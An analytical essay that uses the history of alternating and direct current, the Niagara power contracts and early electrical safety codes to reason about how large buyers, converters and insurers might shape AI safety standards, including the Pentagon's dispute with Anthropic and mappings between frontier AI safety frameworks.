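The line to Buffalo was a separate purchase. Forbes wrote in September 1895 that he had taken bids and chosen the equipment, and that the company had held off installing it only because Buffalo wanted the power "for next to nothing". General Electric built the line and the transformers that fed it, using a Westinghouse design under licence. None of these accounts gives an exact date for General Electric's contract. Wise says that the company offered it work soon after the generator award, because it wanted to keep two competing suppliers. A photograph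 caption in IEEE Power & Energy Magazine dates the transformers to 1895. If the caption is right, General Electric must have installed them in the last months of that year. In either case, the buyer had already chosen the system's current and frequency when General Electric joined.

The size of Westinghouse's winning bid is also uncertain. Edison Tech Center's *Harnessing Niagara Falls* reports that General Electric asked $1 million for the generators and that Westinghouse undercut it by $601,000. That would make his price $399,000, the same figure usually given for his Chicago bid, so the two contracts have probably been confused.

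### How the buyer wrote the specification

In 1892 and 1893 Forbes found the same fault in every generator design offered to the company, so it could not simply pick the best one. Water pressure held up the turbine, the long vertical shaft and the rotating part of the generator, which limited how much they could weigh. The Swiss turbine designers also wanted the rotating part to act as a flywheel and keep the speed steady. Every manufacturer's generator needed an extra flywheel, which made it too heavy.

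In the submitted designs, the generator's rotating part sat inside the fixed part. Forbes instead put the magnets on the outside, in a bell-shaped frame that turned around fixed coils. At the same rotational speed, a kilogram twice as far from the axis stores four times as much energy, so the outer ring provided the flywheel effect with less weight. The company then asked Westinghouse and General Electric to bid on this design.

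In his own account, Forbes takes most of the credit. *Technology Transfer and Turbulence* (Belfield, 1981) describes the generator as joint work between the company's engineers and a Westinghouse team under Lewis Stillwell. According to Edison Tech Center, early versions burned up in testing until Benjamin Lamme and his colleagues at Westinghouse fixed them. The buyer therefore needed a good manufacturer as well as a good specification.

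The turbines also restricted the choice of frequency. Each pair of magnetic poles on a generator produces one full cycle every time the machine turns:

- frequency = pairs of poles × revolutions per second

The company had already specified turbines that ran at 250 revolutions a minute, or 4⅙ a second. A generator on the same shaft had to turn at that speed and needed a whole number of pole pairs, so there were only a few frequencies to choose from.

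| Pairs of poles | Cycles a second | Position in the argument |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 16⅔ | Forbes's preference |
| 6 | 25 | The compromise |
| 8 | 33⅓ | Westinghouse's counter-proposal |
| 10 | 41⅔ | General Electric's bid |

Westinghouse had first offered 30 and 60 cycles, the frequencies of its existing equipment. Neither would work at Niagara, because the generators would have needed 7.2 or 14.4 pairs of poles, and the number of pairs must be whole.

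Forbes wanted the current to reverse as slowly as a good generator allowed, because that suited motors and large machines. He worried that transformers need more iron at a low frequency, so he designed them himself and found that at this size they would still be cheap and would pass on 98½ of every 100 horsepower. Westinghouse objected that lamps would flicker, and the two sides settled on 25 cycles per second. That number came from the speed of a Swiss turbine and an argument between a power company that mainly wanted to run machinery and a manufacturer that also sold lighting, and nobody designing a national system from scratch would have picked it.

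### Why two-phase did not last

The company had sensible reasons to choose two phases. Belfield says European experience had shown that two-phase generators were simpler and three-phase lines were cheaper, and the generators were the most expensive part of the project. The two phases ran on separate pairs of wires, so an engineer could treat them as two ordinary circuits. In a three-phase system, a heavy load on one phase disturbs the voltage on the others, and in 1893 few engineers could calculate by how much. Adams and Forbes also expected to supply houses with single-phase current, which seemed easier to draw from two independent circuits.

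The weakness was copper. Suppose a company wants to send 1,000 kilowatts at 10,000 volts:

- With two phases, it needs four wires carrying 50 amperes each. If each wire has a resistance of 1 ohm, the loss is 4 × 50 × 50, or 10,000 watts.
- With three phases, it needs three wires carrying 57.7 amperes each. The loss is 3 × 57.7 × 57.7, which also comes to about 10,000 watts.

The three-phase line therefore does the same job with one wire fewer, a saving of a quarter of the copper. On a 22-mile line that was worth having, and the Niagara company never sent two-phase current to Buffalo. It used transformers invented by Charles Scott, a Westinghouse engineer, to turn two phases into three for the journey. At the other end, some of the power became DC for the street railways and the Edison company's downtown customers. Some went back to two-phase for lighting in the outer districts, after motor-driven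 generators had raised its frequency to 62.5 cycles. (The engineers preferred 62.5 to 60 because it is exactly two and a half times 25. A motor with 4 poles can drive a generator with 10 to get it, whereas 60 cycles needs 10 poles and 24.)

The power company soon bought from both manufacturers. Westinghouse equipped the first station, which eventually had ten generators. General Electric supplied eleven for the second, also to the buyer's specification of two-phase current at 25 cycles, 5,000 horsepower and 250 revolutions a minute. Belfield notes that General Electric's machines held their voltage three times as steadily as the originals. The last five dropped Forbes's inverted design and put the rotating part back on the inside. Because both manufacturers had built to the same specification, each could offer its own version of the Niagara system to other customers, and power companies in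 Quebec were already copying it.

For its Canadian station, which opened in 1906, the company ordered three-phase generators of 10,000 horsepower. It kept the frequency at 25 cycles per second so that the stations on both sides of the river could work together. The company switched from two-phase but kept its frequency partly because the number of phases was easier to change. A Scott transformer joins two-phase and three-phase circuits with no moving parts. Joining circuits of different frequencies took a motor and a generator, which cost more and wasted more power. The company could therefore drop two-phase gradually, but every new 25-cycle machine made it harder to change the frequency.

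Cheap conversion also let two-phase power stay in use. The General Electric factory in Pittsfield, Massachusetts, which William Stanley's company had built, still used two-phase power when it closed in 1987.

### Four conditions for a deciding buyer

A deciding buyer is a customer whose purchase can settle a standard for people who had no part in it. It has to meet four conditions:

- Size: suppliers will change their product to win its order.
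- Technical competence: it can write a specification and tell whether a product meets it.
- Freedom to choose: it can turn down any one supplier.
- A stake in the result: it loses if the product fails.

The Niagara company easily met the condition that the buyer be large. It first ordered only three generators, but Forbes estimated that each was three or four times as powerful as any yet built, and the first station had room for ten. Westinghouse and General Electric both agreed to bid on a design that neither had proposed.

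The company had to pay for engineering expertise because nobody on its committee was an engineer. By October 1889 the physicist Henry Rowland was already preparing a report on transmission for Adams, and he told Adams in a letter that the whole question was one of cost. Edison wrote on a copy of the letter, filed as *Letter from Henry Augustus Rowland to Edward Dean Adams, October 27th, 1889*, that Adams should hire more professors. He wanted to see a dozen of them sit down to a "Banquet of Boiled Crow". From 1891 to 1893 the company paid foreign consulting engineers $75,872, including the expenses of the commission.

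Hiring experts did not end the problem, because the experts disagreed and the company still had to decide whom to believe. Forbes also complained that manufacturers kept trying to go round him to the financiers. One vice-president, after learning "a little about ohms and volts", began telling him which bids to accept. The Frankfurt line probably did more than the company's own judgement to protect it from bad advice, because the company could compare what the experts had predicted with what had happened.

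The company was fairly free to choose. Adams had left the board of an Edison company in 1889 because he expected to have to decide between the two currents, according to Time. J. P. Morgan invested in the Niagara project and was General Electric's main backer, yet General Electric lost the generator contract. But a 40 per cent tariff and another 10 per cent for freight made European manufacturers, who led the field, too expensive. Adams tried to persuade Charles Brown, one of the engineers behind the Frankfurt line, to start a factory at Niagara, but Brown declined. That left two American firms, and Westinghouse held Tesla's patents. Forbes designed another kind of motor in case manufacturers carried out their threats to sue.

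The company also had a large stake in the result, since its investors had put up £2 million, by Forbes's figure, and would earn nothing from a generator that broke down. This gave Forbes the backing to insist on strict tests of the generators' balance, despite the manufacturer's resistance. But only some kinds of failure threatened the investors' money, and a buyer can care a great deal about whether its machines are reliable and much less about harm to other people. Edison Tech Center reports that 28 people died building the tunnel.

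Niagara therefore comes close to being a deciding buyer, but it mostly decided details. Edison had already fallen far behind the two main AC sellers by 1891. Distance, the usual argument for AC, also mattered less to the company than one might expect. It owned more than a square mile of land around the power station, according to insulators.info's *Distribution of the Electrical Energy from Niagara Falls*, and planned to attract factories there with cheap power. Forbes wrote in 1895 that the directors had no present wish to send current to great distances. For premise 1, this means that the large buyer confirmed the choice of AC and gave it publicity, while its independent influence was on frequency, machine size and the idea of one system for every kind of customer.

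### The US government as a buyer of AI

The US government is the obvious candidate for a buyer whose choice could decide AI safety standards, but it is a smaller customer, relative to its suppliers, than the Niagara company was. In July 2025 the Pentagon announced contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. In February 2026 Anthropic put its revenue at an annual rate of $14 billion. Even if the Pentagon had spent the full $200 million in one year, it would have accounted for less than 2 per cent of Anthropic's sales. A developer can afford to lose a customer of that size. But the government has more leverage than its spending alone gives it, because it can also restrict what its contractors use.

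The federal government has technical competence, but not always in the office that signs the contract. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tests models for dangerous capabilities, while other departments buy them. The government also has more suppliers to choose from than Adams had. Replacing a chatbot is easier than replacing a model built into classified systems. When President Trump ordered agencies to stop using Anthropic's products in February 2026, he gave some of them six months to do it.

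The government's stake is harder to assess. A military that relies on a model has a strong reason to want it to be reliable, since the military will suffer if the model fails. It has less reason to want limits on its own use of the model, which protect people who aren't negotiating the contract.

Federal purchasing rules already include some requirements for how AI models should behave. In April 2025, the Office of Management and Budget told agencies to avoid depending on a single AI vendor. An executive order that July, and further guidance in December, required contracts for language models to include terms on truthfulness and political neutrality. An agency that cancels a contract because a vendor broke those terms can charge the vendor for the cost of removing the model. So the government is willing to write specifications for AI, but these do not set a common test for dangerous capabilities.

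It could do so much as the Niagara company did, by writing one specification and buying from at least two suppliers that met it. For AI, the specification would name an evaluation and fix its settings. Developers sell much the same model to many customers, so a test done for one buyer would inform the others if the results were public. Limits on use, by contrast, apply only to one customer's contract, and the next customer can negotiate different ones.

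### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The best-known dispute over AI procurement has been about limits on use. Anthropic wanted assurances that the Pentagon would not use its model Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused to accept any restrictions, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (October 2026). The Pentagon wanted to be able to use the model for any lawful purpose, and in early 2026 it designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk.

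The Pentagon has a serious argument that elected governments and the law decide how a country's armed forces may act, and that a private company has no mandate to add rules. A commander also needs to know that a supplier will not alter or withdraw a system during an operation because it disapproves. People who like Anthropic's limits might object if another supplier used the same power to impose limits they disliked.

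Anthropic's argument is also serious. A seller is normally free to say what it will not provide, and a buyer that dislikes the terms can go elsewhere. Anthropic said that current models were not reliable enough for weapons that select and attack targets without a human. It also said that surveillance law did not yet account for software that can assemble scattered data about millions of people. If Anthropic is right about the law, "any lawful purpose" permits more than legislators considered.

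The designation went further than a refusal to buy. The Niagara company turned down General Electric's generators, but it could not label General Electric a risk or discourage others from dealing with it. A government can do both, so its choice of supplier puts more pressure on the losing company than a private buyer's would.

The courts have disagreed about whether the government acted lawfully. In August 2026 a federal court in California found that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld a parallel designation by two votes to one. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was itself a security risk. The two rulings concern separate designations made under different laws, so the second did not simply overturn the first. Anthropic asked the full appeals court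 on 13 October to rehear the case. The September ruling still stood in mid-November, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (November 2026).

The Pentagon had other suppliers. Within hours of the government's break with Anthropic, OpenAI announced an agreement for classified work. OpenAI said its agreement also ruled out mass domestic surveillance and protected human control over weapons. But the terms it published allowed all lawful uses and tied the limit on weapons to existing law and Pentagon policy. Whether those terms protect people as well as Anthropic's depends on how likely the law and the policy are to stay the same.

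A large buyer can select against a safety restriction. The Pentagon had the technical staff to understand what Anthropic was asking for and was free to refuse it, and it preferred a supplier with fewer conditions. Anthropic lost a customer and gained a damaging label, and other developers that want defence work now know that the same may happen to them if they insist on such conditions. But the Pentagon has not set the terms for the whole market. Anthropic is still one of the leading developers, as one would expect when the buyer accounts for so little of its revenue.

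### Large commercial buyers

There is less evidence about companies. Apple comes closest to meeting the four conditions. In January 2026 it and Google announced that Apple would base its own AI models on Google's Gemini models. Apple sells to a very large number of people, has AI engineers who can judge what it is buying, had other developers to choose from, and would share the blame if the product embarrassed its customers. It obtained a term that mattered to its reputation: its AI features would keep running on Apple's devices and servers, under Apple's privacy rules. Neither company announced that Apple had asked for any particular test of dangerous capabilities.

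Other large buyers are less independent. Microsoft owns a large share of OpenAI, and Amazon and Google have both invested heavily in Anthropic, whose models they sell through their cloud services. Each could demand stricter testing from a developer it part-owns, and might get it more easily than an outsider would. But each also profits when that developer releases a model sooner. None of them is likely to sell its shares before choosing a model, the way Adams gave up his seat on the Edison board before choosing a current.

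## Why alternating current spread and direct current survived

The Niagara company chose AC, but in 1901 its two largest customers turned much of what they bought into DC. Millard identifies the largest as the company that ran Buffalo's streetcars, which needed DC at 600 volts. The second, the city's lighting company, made DC at 220 volts for lamps and 550 for motors. The aluminium works beside the falls also needed DC, because it separated metal from ore with a current that had to keep flowing the same way. Wise reports that electrochemical plants like this one soon used more of Niagara's power than Buffalo did. (He says they all required DC, which goes too far. Furnaces that made carborundum, an abrasive, used electricity only for heat and could run on AC.)

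AC had therefore become the usual way to send power over a distance, while many customers kept using DC. Economists' simple model of how one technology drives out another helps explain why AC took decades to replace DC.

### Arthur's model of lock-in

The model depends on network effects. Each new telephone subscriber, for example, gives the others another person to call. In electricity, new customers helped mostly by lowering costs. A station with more customers could install larger, more efficient generators, and the machines that powered lamps at night could run streetcars by day. Lock-in occurs when an early lead makes switching too costly, even to something better.

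*Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (Arthur, 1989) showed how network effects can produce lock-in. In its basic model, buyers arrive one at a time in random order, and each makes a permanent choice between two technologies. Half naturally prefer one and half prefer the other, but everyone also values a technology more if earlier buyers have chosen it.

Suppose the technologies are DC and AC. To a buyer who prefers DC:

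- value of DC = 5 + 0.1 × number of DC users
- value of AC = 3 + 0.1 × number of AC users

For a buyer who prefers AC, the 5 and the 3 are swapped. At first everyone buys their favourite, and the lead drifts back and forth as in a long series of coin tosses. Once AC is more than 20 users ahead, its network is worth over 2 more than DC's, which outweighs a DC buyer's preference. From then on everyone buys AC, and its lead can only grow. The same would happen with DC if it got more than 20 users ahead.

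Arthur proved that the market must eventually lock in to one of the two technologies. With these numbers, that takes 441 buyers on average, and nobody can predict which technology will win because the result depends on the order in which buyers happen to arrive.

Chance has this much influence only because the buyers are evenly divided. If 55 per cent of them preferred AC, DC would win about 1.5 per cent of the time. At 60 per cent, it would win about once in 5,000 tries. Anyone who thinks DC might easily have won therefore needs to argue that the two systems suited roughly equal numbers of buyers, or that DC's head start was large enough to offset the difference.

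DC had a head start of 31 stations at the end of 1887. If each station counted as one user in this example, DC would already have locked in. The numbers in the example are invented, so this does not test Arthur's theory, but it does suggest that the simple version leaves out how local most network effects in electricity were. A new station in Syracuse gained little from Edison's stations in New York City because no wire joined them, so its owner could choose between AC and DC almost as if those stations did not exist. The owner of a local station had much more to lose by switching to AC where Edison had already wired the district and sold motors to its shops.

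### What a converter changes

Suppose there are now 70 AC users and 30 DC users, and a converter between the two systems becomes available. It costs a DC buyer 1 and gives users of both systems the benefit of all 100. The choice for the buyer who prefers DC is:

| | Value of DC | Value of AC | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| No converter | 5 + 3 = 8 | 3 + 7 = 10 | AC |
| Converter | 5 + 10 − 1 = 14 | 3 + 10 = 13 | DC |

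With a converter, the buyer gets the same network benefit of 10 from either current, so the size of AC's lead no longer matters. The buyer keeps DC because its value of 5, minus 1 for the converter, is still more than AC's value of 3. This holds as long as the converter costs less than 2, the amount by which the buyer values DC over AC. AC users also gain, because their network grows from 70 to 100.

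### The rotary converter

The rotary converter did this for electricity by turning AC into DC. Engineers could already use an AC motor to drive a DC generator, but that took two machines, and all the power had to pass through both. In 1887 an independent inventor, Charles Bradley, combined them into one. The coils of a DC generator produce AC as they turn, and a rotating switch called a commutator makes the current flow one way. Bradley's design fed AC into these coils from outside, so they turned as a motor and DC came out at the commutator.

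According to Wise, Bradley's lawyer thought the idea was too obvious to patent, but the lawyer's partner applied anyway and got the patent. Thomson-Houston acquired it in 1890, which is how General Electric came to own it.

With rotary converters, a power company could close its small DC stations and build one large AC station outside the city. The new station sent high-voltage AC to substations in the old DC districts, where transformers lowered the voltage and converters fed DC into the existing mains. Customers kept their motors and meters. ETHW traces the idea of replacing several DC stations with substations to an 1886 report by Frank Sprague, whose motors had made Edison's system profitable. Many substations had batteries, which helped at busy times and kept the supply going if a generator failed.

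In their 1988 study, Paul David and Julie Ann Bunn treat the rotary converter as a gateway technology, the economists' term for a converter, and argue that it did much to make AC dominant. The converter kept DC in use, but it also let a company with a DC district buy AC generators without replacing its customers' equipment. Before it was available, such a company could adopt AC only by replacing equipment that still worked, much of which belonged to its customers.

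The example above leaves this out because each buyer makes a single choice between AC and DC. A power company had to choose both how to transmit power and how to deliver it, and the converter let it use AC for one and DC for the other.

### How direct current lasted until 2007

In 1896 Charles Steinmetz, General Electric's leading mathematician, advised power companies to deliver DC wherever there were enough customers to pay for a substation, and AC where customers were sparse. According to ETHW, DC remained the main supply in American cities for the next three decades.

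Direct current survived in large part because of motors. AC motors had improved since 1888, but according to Millard they were still hard to start under load. Streetcars and lifts needed a strong pull from a standstill and good control of speed, and DC motors were better at both. Much of the money in the 1890s was also in streetcars. Once cities in America and Europe had settled on about 600 volts DC for them, changing would have meant replacing the cars, substations and overhead wires at roughly the same time.

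Local politics also protected small DC networks, especially in Britain. In 1888 the engineer Sebastian Ferranti began building a huge AC station at Deptford, intended to supply much of London at 10,000 volts. The station needed a very large market to cover its costs, but London's local authorities preferred to keep control of their own smaller and more expensive supplies. Millard blames the authorities for the scheme's failure.

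By the early 1900s, systems that combined AC and DC were the dominant form of electricity supply. Engineers were still arguing, but by 1901 they were arguing over whether to use mixed systems or AC throughout.

The all-AC side won slowly. AC motors improved, and by 1920 most American power companies thought substations cost too much. New York's power company was the last large one to begin changing over, in 1928. It stopped extending its DC network but kept serving its existing DC customers. Seventy years later more than 4,600 remained, according to The Electricity Forum's *NYC pulls plug on DC service*. The company then set out to end the service, and by 2006 it had only 60 DC customers. On 14 November 2007 Fred Simms, who had worked there for 52 years, cut a ceremonial cable in a Manhattan street, according to the Lawrence Journal-World's *AC wins ‘war of currents’ in NYC*.

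DC had already returned to long-distance transmission, where AC had beaten it most clearly. A long cable stores electric charge, and AC has to charge and discharge the cable with every reversal. This uses up part of the cable's capacity, and under the sea the effect becomes severe within some tens of miles. DC avoids the problem because it charges the cable only once. Engineers in the 1890s could not exploit this because they had no good way to convert large amounts of high-voltage AC to DC and back. Later electronic converters could do it without moving parts, and since the 1950s power companies have used high-voltage DC for undersea cables and very long lines on land.

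DC is also attractive inside data centres, where computers and backup batteries both run on it. *Edison's Final Revenge* (Schneider, 2008) describes a Californian study of centres that converted AC to DC once and then distributed the DC. This arrangement improved efficiency by 5 per cent over the best AC equipment and by 28 per cent over typical AC equipment.

### Whether AC had to win

The Roots of Progress argues that DC was "doomed from the start" by physics and economics. DC had no equivalent of the transformer, and customers were always going to want power from more than a mile away.

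The historian Thomas Hughes, who wrote about Brown's campaign, later rejected this kind of explanation in his book *Networks of Power*. Daniel Little's essay *Thomas Hughes on electric power as a sociotechnical system* (2020) summarises his view that the people building electrical systems often faced choices with no single correct technical answer, and that their decisions depended on laws, finance and politics as well as engineering. David and Bunn add the timing of inventions to these factors, above all the timing of the converter.

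The economic explanation for AC's spread seems stronger than the physical one, because DC could also be transmitted over long distances. From 1906, a system designed by the Swiss engineer René Thury carried it more than 100 miles, from Moûtiers in the Alps to Lyon. Thury connected many generators in series so that their voltages added up, and used a similar chain of motors at the receiving end to drive local generators. The system worked for decades, but it needed heavy rotating machines, carefully insulated from the ground, to do what an AC line did with a transformer, so a company starting from nothing would rarely have picked it.

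In *At last, a remedy for chronic QWERTY-skepticism!*, David (1999) sets two conditions for saying that history decided an outcome. First, more than one path must have been open, each stable enough that people who took it would not soon have switched to another. Second, whatever determined the path taken must have had little to do with the long-run consequences we now care about.

The electrical case meets the second condition fairly well. Morgan chose General Electric's managers for their financial results, and the merger helped to end Edison's resistance to AC. It is much less clear that the case meets the first condition, because an industry that had stayed with DC for transmission would have faced constant pressure from anyone who could use transformers to send hydroelectric power to distant customers.

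Frequency meets both conditions better. In the 1890s Tokyo's electric company bought German generators that ran at 50 cycles a second, and Osaka's bought American ones that ran at 60. Neither frequency had a decisive advantage, but Japan is still divided between them. Converters join the two halves, but their limited capacity leaves much of the incompatibility in place. When an earthquake and tsunami shut down power stations in the east in 2011, the converters could carry only about a gigawatt from the west, far less than the east had lost.

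### The dispute over lock-in stories

The argument about AC is part of a larger one about whether markets get stuck with bad technologies. Arthur gave an example in which they do. Technology A is worth 10 to its first user and gains 0.1 with each additional user, while technology B starts at 4 and gains 0.3. Every newcomer chooses A, although everyone would be better off with B once it had more than 30 users.

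Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis answered that the buyers and sellers in this example are strangely passive. According to Puffert's summary in *Path dependence*, they argue that the owner of B can sell it below cost at first and raise the price later. With Arthur's numbers, discounts totalling about 63 would win the first 20 buyers. Once B had 90 users, it would be worth 31 to the next buyer, compared with 10 for A with no users, so the seller could easily recover the discounts.

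This objection has force in the electrical case, because both currents had wealthy companies behind them. Manufacturers sold plants below cost and accepted their customers' bonds, much as Liebowitz and Margolis would expect. But a seller invests in B only after recognising that B will turn out better. In 1890 even Westinghouse recommended compressed air for Niagara, and the commission in London rejected AC the next year. Puffert notes more generally that most well-known cases of lock-in involved this kind of poor foresight.

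The best-known case is the typewriter keyboard. *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (David, 1985) argued that schools first taught touch typing on the QWERTY layout, offices bought machines to suit the typists, and new typists then learned the layout that offices had. It cited wartime US Navy experiments in which retraining typists on August Dvorak's rival layout paid for itself within ten days.

Liebowitz and Margolis tracked down the Navy's report and found it unconvincing. *The Market Process and the Economics of QWERTY* (Lewin, 2001), a sympathetic review of their work, notes that Dvorak owned the patent on his keyboard and was the Navy's leading expert on time-and-motion studies, so he may well have been involved in the tests. A more careful government study in 1956 found no advantage in retraining typists. Liebowitz and Margolis also claimed that nobody had documented a case of people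 staying with an inferior technology when switching would have been worth the full cost.

David (2000), in *Path dependence, its critics and the quest for ‘historical economics’*, replied that his critics were attacking a claim he had not made. An outcome is path dependent if it depends on the order of earlier events, even if it is a good one. He also objected to their test, which looks for cases where everybody would gain from switching even after paying all the costs. He argued that such cases will be rare almost by definition, because sensible people would already have switched. The test also leaves out the costs that people face only because of an earlier choice they could have made differently.

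Liebowitz and Margolis seem to be right that QWERTY is not much worse than its rival, and that retraining the world's typists would cost more than it saved. David is right that we can infer little from this about whether the original choice was good. New York's DC service illustrates both points. Running the old mains until the customers' motors wore out was probably sensible, but few people starting again in 1928 would have built them.

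It seems very likely that AC would have taken over long-distance transmission whatever Edison, Morgan or Adams had done. How soon it did so, how long cities kept DC and which frequencies survived could much more easily have turned out differently.

Premise 1 is therefore wrong about the result as well as the causes. In the 1890s the industry adopted a combination of AC and DC, so the public contest, the merger and the large buyer did not settle the choice between them. Companies transmitted power as AC because it cost less, and the rotary converter let them put off deciding how to deliver it, in some places for a century.

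### Converters for AI safety practices

Rival AI developers might also manage without choosing one set of practices, if someone could translate between them. Some converters of this kind exist.

The most developed mappings between AI frameworks connect government documents. In October 2023, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology and Singapore's media and technology regulator published a mapping between the American AI Risk Management Framework and AI Verify, Singapore's testing framework. A company that has followed one can look up which parts of the other it has already covered. Both frameworks are voluntary and cover AI systems in general, not the most dangerous capabilities of frontier models.

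METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* describes what frontier developers' safety frameworks have in common, such as capability thresholds and security for the model's files. It helps readers find the matching passages, but it does not establish that one company's danger level is equivalent to another's. There is no generally accepted table that does so.

Such a table would be hard to write. In the 2025 versions of their frameworks, Anthropic and OpenAI both had a threshold for models that could help people with basic technical training make biological weapons. Anthropic asked whether the model would help such people significantly, while OpenAI asked whether it gave them meaningful help beyond the tools available in 2021. Google DeepMind's threshold referred to people with low to medium resources and to the expected increase in large-scale harm. A model could plausibly cross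 one of these thresholds and not the others.

To settle this, someone would have to go beyond the wording, run each developer's tests on the same group of models, and see whether the same models crossed the threshold under each. Free software such as Inspect, from the British government's AI Security Institute, makes part of that easier because it can run one test on models from different developers. But the developers would also have to share tests they keep private, some because they contain dangerous information.

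Developers would save the most work if several regulators accepted the same report in place of their own, but this seems to happen only in part. California's frontier AI law allows the state to accept compliance with a federal rule on reporting serious incidents, if that rule is at least about as strict as the state's own. The provision covers only incidents, and it doesn't apply in the other direction. Several governments do not yet seem to have accepted any one full safety report on a frontier model in this way.

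Bradley's converter turned the AC a streetcar company bought into usable DC, and the company knew at once if the machine failed. A mapping between two safety frameworks, by contrast, can show that one developer's protections are weaker than another's, but it cannot make them stronger. If regulators accepted each other's reports without first agreeing on a minimum, a developer could satisfy all of them by meeting the weakest requirements.

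## How electrical safety rules were written

The spread of AC saved copper, but it did not fix the badly insulated wire that started fires and killed linemen. It also brought a new hazard close to people's homes: when the insulation inside a transformer fails, the street's high voltage can reach a lamp socket. At the National Conference on Standard Electrical Rules in March 1896, William Brophy, an inspector from Boston, reported two fatal accidents caused by faulty transformer insulation, one in Boston and one in nearby Winchester.

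Fire insurers did most of the early work on rules for safe wiring, starting five years before Westinghouse sold his first AC system.

### The insurers' rules of 1881

In a letter in May 1881, Edison assured New York's fire insurers that his system was "absolutely free from any possible danger from fire". *Electricity for the Entertainment Electrician & Technician*, a manual for stage electricians, quotes the letter and reports at least 23 electrical fires in New England by the end of that year. Arc lights probably caused most of them. In a January 1882 bulletin, the Edison Electric Light Company complained that arc-light fires had prejudiced insurers against electric lighting in general.

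The insurers did not take Edison's word for it. On 19 October 1881, eleven months before Pearl Street opened, the New York Board of Fire Underwriters adopted five rules:

- Wires had to conduct 50 per cent better than the lamps required, which cuts the heat in the wire by a third.
- Every wire needed a double coat of approved insulation.
- Wires had to be at least 2½ inches apart for incandescent lamps and 8 inches for arc lamps, in places where a surveyor could inspect them.
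- Arc lamps needed glass globes, closed at the bottom to catch sparks.
- A building that took power from outside needed a switch where the wires came in.

The insurers also required anyone who wanted electric light to apply for permission and to send in three feet of the wire with an electrician's certificate of how much current it could carry. By contrast, the Edison company later advised buyers to rely on a supplier's reputation.

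The insurers were guarding against burned buildings, the losses they paid for, so they probably accepted the "undertaker's wire" that Brown complained about because its covering resisted fire. Rubber insulation protected workers better from shock, but it burned fiercely. As late as 1899, the Associated Factory Mutual Fire Insurance Companies' *Rules for Installing Electric Light and Power Apparatus* therefore recommended a covering similar to that of undertaker's wire for generator rooms with many wires.

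### William Merrill's laboratory

The Chicago world's fair of 1893 put miles of new wiring inside buildings made of plaster and jute. Insurers considered refusing to cover the fair, but the Chicago insurers instead sent for William Merrill, a young electrical engineer who inspected wiring for insurers in Boston. Merrill had already proposed a laboratory to test electrical products before they went on sale, but his employers had turned him down. Underwriters Laboratories' *Engineering Progress* (2016), the organisation's authorised history, partly credits his inspections for the insurers' decision to issue policies for the fair.

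Merrill got his laboratory, a room above a fire patrol's stables in Chicago, in 1894 with money from insurers and some manufacturers. In his first report, in March, he agreed with a manufacturer that its asbestos paper was fireproof but rejected the claim that it did not absorb moisture. In 1895 he and his small staff completed 75 tests on a budget of $3,000. The business later became Underwriters Laboratories.

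(The same history acknowledges that early fire testing helped to make asbestos popular in houses and schools. Asbestos dust later proved deadly, but that was not a loss that a fire insurer would have seen.)

A laboratory report has little effect unless somebody acts on it. The Factory Mutuals, which insured mills, published lists of approved fittings, revised quarterly. They advised mill owners to require in every wiring contract that the contractor follow the insurers' rules and use only listed fittings. A manufacturer whose switch failed the test could lose sales to every mill that included this requirement. According to Underwriters Laboratories, when it criticised some automatic sprinklers, their makers visited and began to improve them.

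Insurance premiums gave the owner a reason to cooperate. As an invented example, suppose a mill worth $100,000 has a 1 in 200 chance each year of burning down because of careless wiring, and a 1 in 1,000 chance if the wiring follows the rules. The insurer's average loss falls from $500 a year to $100. It could take $300 off the annual premium and still gain $100 a year, and an owner who had spent $1,500 on better wiring would get the money back in five years. An insurer with 1,000 such mills would expect five wiring fires a year if the wiring was careless and one if it followed the rules, so it would soon find out whether the rules worked. This reasoning explains why insurers were willing to pay for tests.

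Manufacturers later paid for the tests, whether or not their products passed. In the 1910s about half the products failed, which is some evidence that the fees had not corrupted the laboratory, although the figure comes from the laboratory's own history.

### The conference of March 1896

By 1896 there were too many electrical rules. In New York City, five offices inspected electrical work. C. H. Wilmerding, president of the National Electric Light Association, complained that power companies often had to throw out large stocks of material because it no longer met the rules. Companies therefore had a financial reason, largely separate from safety, to want a common safety standard, since it is cheaper to buy material for one set of rules than for five.

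An earlier attempt to write a joint code had nearly succeeded. In August 1890, the month of Kemmler's execution, representatives of Edison, Westinghouse and Thomson-Houston met fourteen insurance organisations at Cape May, New Jersey, and agreed on the outline of a code. A committee finished the code and insurers adopted it, but the president of the new joint body never called another meeting. Insurers then revised the rules without the electrical companies, and the versions diverged.

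The association tried again on 18 and 19 March 1896, at the headquarters of the American Society of Mechanical Engineers in New York. Delegates came from associations of insurers, architects, electrical engineers, fire engineers, street railways and power companies. Telegraph and telephone companies, General Electric and Westinghouse also sent people. Arthur Kennelly, who had helped Harold Brown electrocute dogs, attended as an expert on the heating of wires.

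According to the minutes, the delegates unanimously elected William Hammer of the National Electric Light Association as chairman. Later accounts often name Francis Crocker, the electrical engineers' delegate, as chairman instead, perhaps because he is listed first on the drafting committee. The trade magazine Electrical Contractor names the right chairman but wrongly credits the meeting with creating the Underwriters' National Electric Association, which had sent a delegate.

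Alfred Stone, an architect, asked whether companies that made electrical equipment ought to help write the rules for it. A committee proposed that manufacturers' representatives should have every privilege at future conferences except a vote on the rules, and the meeting agreed. According to Stone, the committee member who most strongly supported this limit was himself from a manufacturer. That was almost certainly S. D. Greene of General Electric. In 1890 Edison and Westinghouse had each asked legislators for a rule that would hurt only the other. Six years later both manufacturers were arguing about fuses at a meeting where neither could expect to control the result.

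### What the codes disagreed about

Hammer's committee had printed five codes for comparison, three American and two British, and also had a rough translation of a German one. The codes disagreed most measurably about how much current a wire could safely carry. For 0000, the thickest wire in the standard gauge, the power companies' code and the Factory Mutuals' code allowed 175 amperes. The code of the National Board of Fire Underwriters, another group of insurers, allowed 218.

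Kennelly explained that the codes differed because they assumed different limits on heating. He thought a wire was safe from fire if a person could keep a hand closed around it, which was possible up to about 122°F. On an 86°F summer day, the wire could therefore warm by up to 36°F.

| Basis for the limit | Rise allowed at full load |
|---|---|
| Power companies and Factory Mutuals | 18°F |
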